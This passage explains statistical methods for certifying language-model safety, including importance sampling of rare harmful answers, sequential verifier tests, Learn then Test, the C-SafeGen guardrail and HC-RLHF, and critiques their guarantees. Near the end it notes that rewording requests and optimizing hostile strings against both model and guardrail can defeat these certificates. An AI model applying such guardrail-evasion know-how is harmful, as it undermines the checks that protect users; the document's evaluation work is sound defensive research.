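The average weight, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. Suppose the original model has only one harmful answer, with a probability of 0.0001, and the unsafe version gives it a probability of 0.2. The answer appears in about a fifth of the draws from the unsafe version and counts for 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 each time, so the average is about 0.0001. With 500 draws from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of not seeing the answer.

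The unsafe version of the model must stay close enough to the original to make the same kinds of harmful statements. Angell and colleagues therefore tune how strongly they alter the model, how much of the original they mix back in, and how soon they switch to the original for the rest of the answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

However, the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, some of which are far below one in a million. Importance sampling also doesn't give a guaranteed upper bound. If the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harm that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may not show the error. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most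 commercial models.

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A bound for one prompt may therefore be almost useless for predicting the rate when the same question is worded differently.

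To predict the risk on new prompts, they use the whole spread of estimates. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose rate of harmful answers is at most t, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

If one prompt in 1,000 has a rate above 10%, then 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. Predictions from 30% of the reworded requests agreed well with results on the other 70%. But the split was random and each request had 25 versions, so nearly all the prompts in the 70% were rewordings of requests in the 30%. Prompts on new topics would be a harder test.

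### Deciding whether to answer a prompt

Mohandas applies a test while the system is in use. His chance-constrained inference aims to limit how often a model gives false or otherwise invalid answers to a particular prompt. The system draws answers one at a time, has an automatic verifier check each one, and computes the share of violations so far. For 95% confidence, it allows a margin of

m = √( ln(40 · log₂(2n)) / (2n) )

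after n answers. If the observed share plus m is at or below the permitted rate, the system declares the prompt feasible and releases the next answer it draws. If the share minus m is above the permitted rate, it declares the prompt infeasible and gives no answer. Otherwise it continues, and it abstains if it reaches a maximum number of draws. The formula is meant to hold at every n simultaneously, so the system may stop as soon as the evidence suffices, unlike the developer who extended a sample from 299 to 473.

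Because of this flexibility, the test needs 296 clean answers to support a limit of 10%, whereas a sample of fixed size needs only 29. Mohandas set the limit at 40% and allowed up to 40 draws from Llama-3.3-70B. Even if all 40 had been clean, they could not have supported a limit below about 26%.

The system accepted every easy question, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. But the reported sample counts do not fit the formula. With a limit of 40%, accepting a prompt requires at least 17 clean answers, but easy questions took 9.3 on average. Rejecting a prompt requires at least seven answers, but hard questions took an average of 6.1. The experiment may have used a different margin from the published one, so the results are weak evidence for the stated guarantee.

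The guarantee also requires independent answers, and Mohandas warns that very low randomness or shared computation between draws can make them dependent. The 95% confidence applies to each prompt separately, so if 10,000 prompts all had violation rates above the limit, the system could wrongly accept up to about 500 of them.

The system releases a new answer that the verifier has not checked, and at a limit of 40% it may well be wrong. The system could instead release an earlier answer that the verifier has already approved, as rejection sampling does. The certificate is more useful when checking every released answer would be too slow, and when many users ask the same question.

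### Choosing among several settings

A developer who tests ten thresholds and keeps one that passes is more likely to accept an unacceptable threshold, as with stopping early. If all ten are unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% when the tests are independent, and could be as high as 50% when they aren't.

Learn then Test, a statistical method from 2021, corrects for this. It is related to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use held-out examples to attach guarantees to a model's results without assumptions about how the model works. Conformal risk control extends the guarantees from the chance of an error to the average of other measures of harm. These methods do assume that the held-out examples and the later ones come from the same source.

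For each setting, the developer tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit. The p-value is the probability of getting results at least as good as the observed ones if the risk were exactly at the limit. With n outputs, all clean, and a limit of 1%, it is 0.99^n. Under the Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, the developer accepts a setting only if its p-value is at most 5% divided by the number of settings. With ten settings, each needs a p-value of at most 0.005, which takes 528 clean outputs instead of the 299 needed for a single setting. The developer can then use any setting that passes, with at most a 5% chance that an unacceptable one is among them.

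*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this to a system that checks text as the model writes it. A guardrail model, a classifier for unsafe content, scores each claim, which is roughly a sentence or line. If the "safe" score does not exceed the highest unsafe score by a chosen margin, the system deletes the claim and writes another. If the replacements keep failing, the system disturbs the language model's stored internal state to get more varied text.

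The certified risk is the guardrail's own unsafe score, a number between 0 and 1. There are two certificates. One gives an upper bound on the risk of a fixed setting. The other uses Learn then Test to find the settings that keep the risk within a permitted limit.

The 95% upper bound on the true average score is the tighter of the bounds given by two inequalities. If 500 held-out prompts have an average score of 0.05, the upper bound is about 0.075. If all n scores are zero, it reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula for a clean sample.

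The proof by Kang and colleagues limits the average score of generated texts, although their theorem is worded as if it limited the score of a single text. The earlier Model B averages 0.077, so it could receive a certificate for a risk of 0.10 even though 8% of its outputs score 0.95. A developer who wants to limit the share of texts above a threshold can apply the same method to the violation rate, which is also an average.

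The tests used two Llama models, a permitted risk of 0.10, and harmful requests with added text designed to defeat safety training. Average risk stayed below 0.10 at every certified setting, and a larger margin gave lower scores. When it reused stored computations from earlier claims, the system took less than 5 seconds per answer. Choosing the best of ten complete answers took more than 40 seconds and left a higher average risk.

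They also claim that, without the disturbances, rewriting claim by claim produces P*, the model's own distribution restricted to passing texts. This is not true in general. Suppose a model starts with A or B equally often and both pass, but the next claim passes 10% of the time after A and 90% after B. In P*, only 10% of texts start with A. The claim-by-claim method keeps rewriting the second claim until it passes, so half of its texts still start with A. The error doesn't affect the certificates, which depend only on the scores of the finished texts.

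### A safety test after training

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test to constrained training. Their method, HC-RLHF, modifies Safe RLHF and has three stages:

1. It sets aside part of the prompts for a final test.
2. It trains the model on the rest under a stricter limit than the one it has to meet. The average cost plus a margin must stay below the limit, and the margin grows with the spread of the costs.
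3. It has the trained model answer the reserved prompts and computes an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found."

The bound in the last stage is

average cost + t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of reserved prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. Suppose that the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.1 and s is 3. With 4,000 reserved prompts, the bound is −0.04 and the model passes. With 400, it is 0.09 and the same average fails.

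Training uses a stricter limit than the final test because a model whose true average was exactly at the test's limit would fail about 90% of the time. Training also reuses the same data repeatedly, so a low average on that data may be partly luck.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method has at most a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, and the developer can choose a different limit. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation for large samples, and that later prompts come from the same distribution as those in the sample.

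The 10% is the maximum chance that a run of the whole procedure, including the choice of data, returns an unsafe model, meaning one whose average cost exceeds the limit. It does not mean that 90% of outputs are safe. It also does not mean that 90% of returned models are safe, because a run that returns no model counts as a success. If 92 runs in 100 returned nothing and the other eight returned unsafe models, the guarantee would still hold.

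In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This supports a failure rate of at most 9.5% by the formula for clean samples, just under the permitted 10%. But every trained model passed the final test, so the experiment does not show that the test can reject an unsafe model. In another comparison, with one run for each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

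A more basic problem is that nothing in the training of Chittepu and colleagues' cost model ties a cost of zero to what people consider safe. Safe RLHF uses safety labels to fix the zero of its cost scale, but Chittepu and colleagues leave out those labels and train only on comparisons. Their test can show with confidence that the average cost is below zero, but this doesn't establish that people would consider the text safe.

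### Different prompts, determined users and wrong labels

All the guarantees above depend on the prompts used in the test. Suppose ordinary prompts lead to violations 0.1% of the time and a rare kind does 10% of the time. If the rare kind makes up 1% of use, the overall rate is 0.2%. If its share grows to 10%, the overall rate rises to about 1.1%, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer can allow for a limited shift. If no prompt becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test, the violation rate can't become more than ten times as high. But this limit doesn't cover prompts that were missing from the test.

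Users who look for failures cause this kind of shift. They can also repeat a prompt, and at a violation rate of 0.1% per answer, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one violation. C-SafeGen's tests included hostile prompts, but the researchers had optimized the added strings against the language model alone. An attacker could optimize against both the model and the guardrail, and the certificate would not cover the result.

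Even without hostile users, a service that writes a million answers a day with a 0.1% violation rate produces about 1,000 violations daily. To average no more than one a day, it would need a rate of one in a million, and it would take about three million samples with no violations to support that claim. Importance sampling can make such low rates measurable, but it gives only estimates.

Finally, these methods count a text as a violation when the classifier or verifier labels it one. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* lists the texts on which two classifiers disagreed most. One was a graphic pornographic prompt that a model continued with a link to a video site. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, scored it 0.97, and Perspective scored it 0.018. With a threshold of 0.1, the text is a violation under Llama Guard but not under Perspective. Both scores may be correct under each classifier's own definition,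 since an advertisement can be sexual without being rude.

Human labels can reduce the uncertainty about how many toxic texts the classifier passes, but generating more samples can't. A developer can have people read a random sample of the texts that passed. If they find no toxic text among 2,995, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of passing texts are toxic by those readers' standards.
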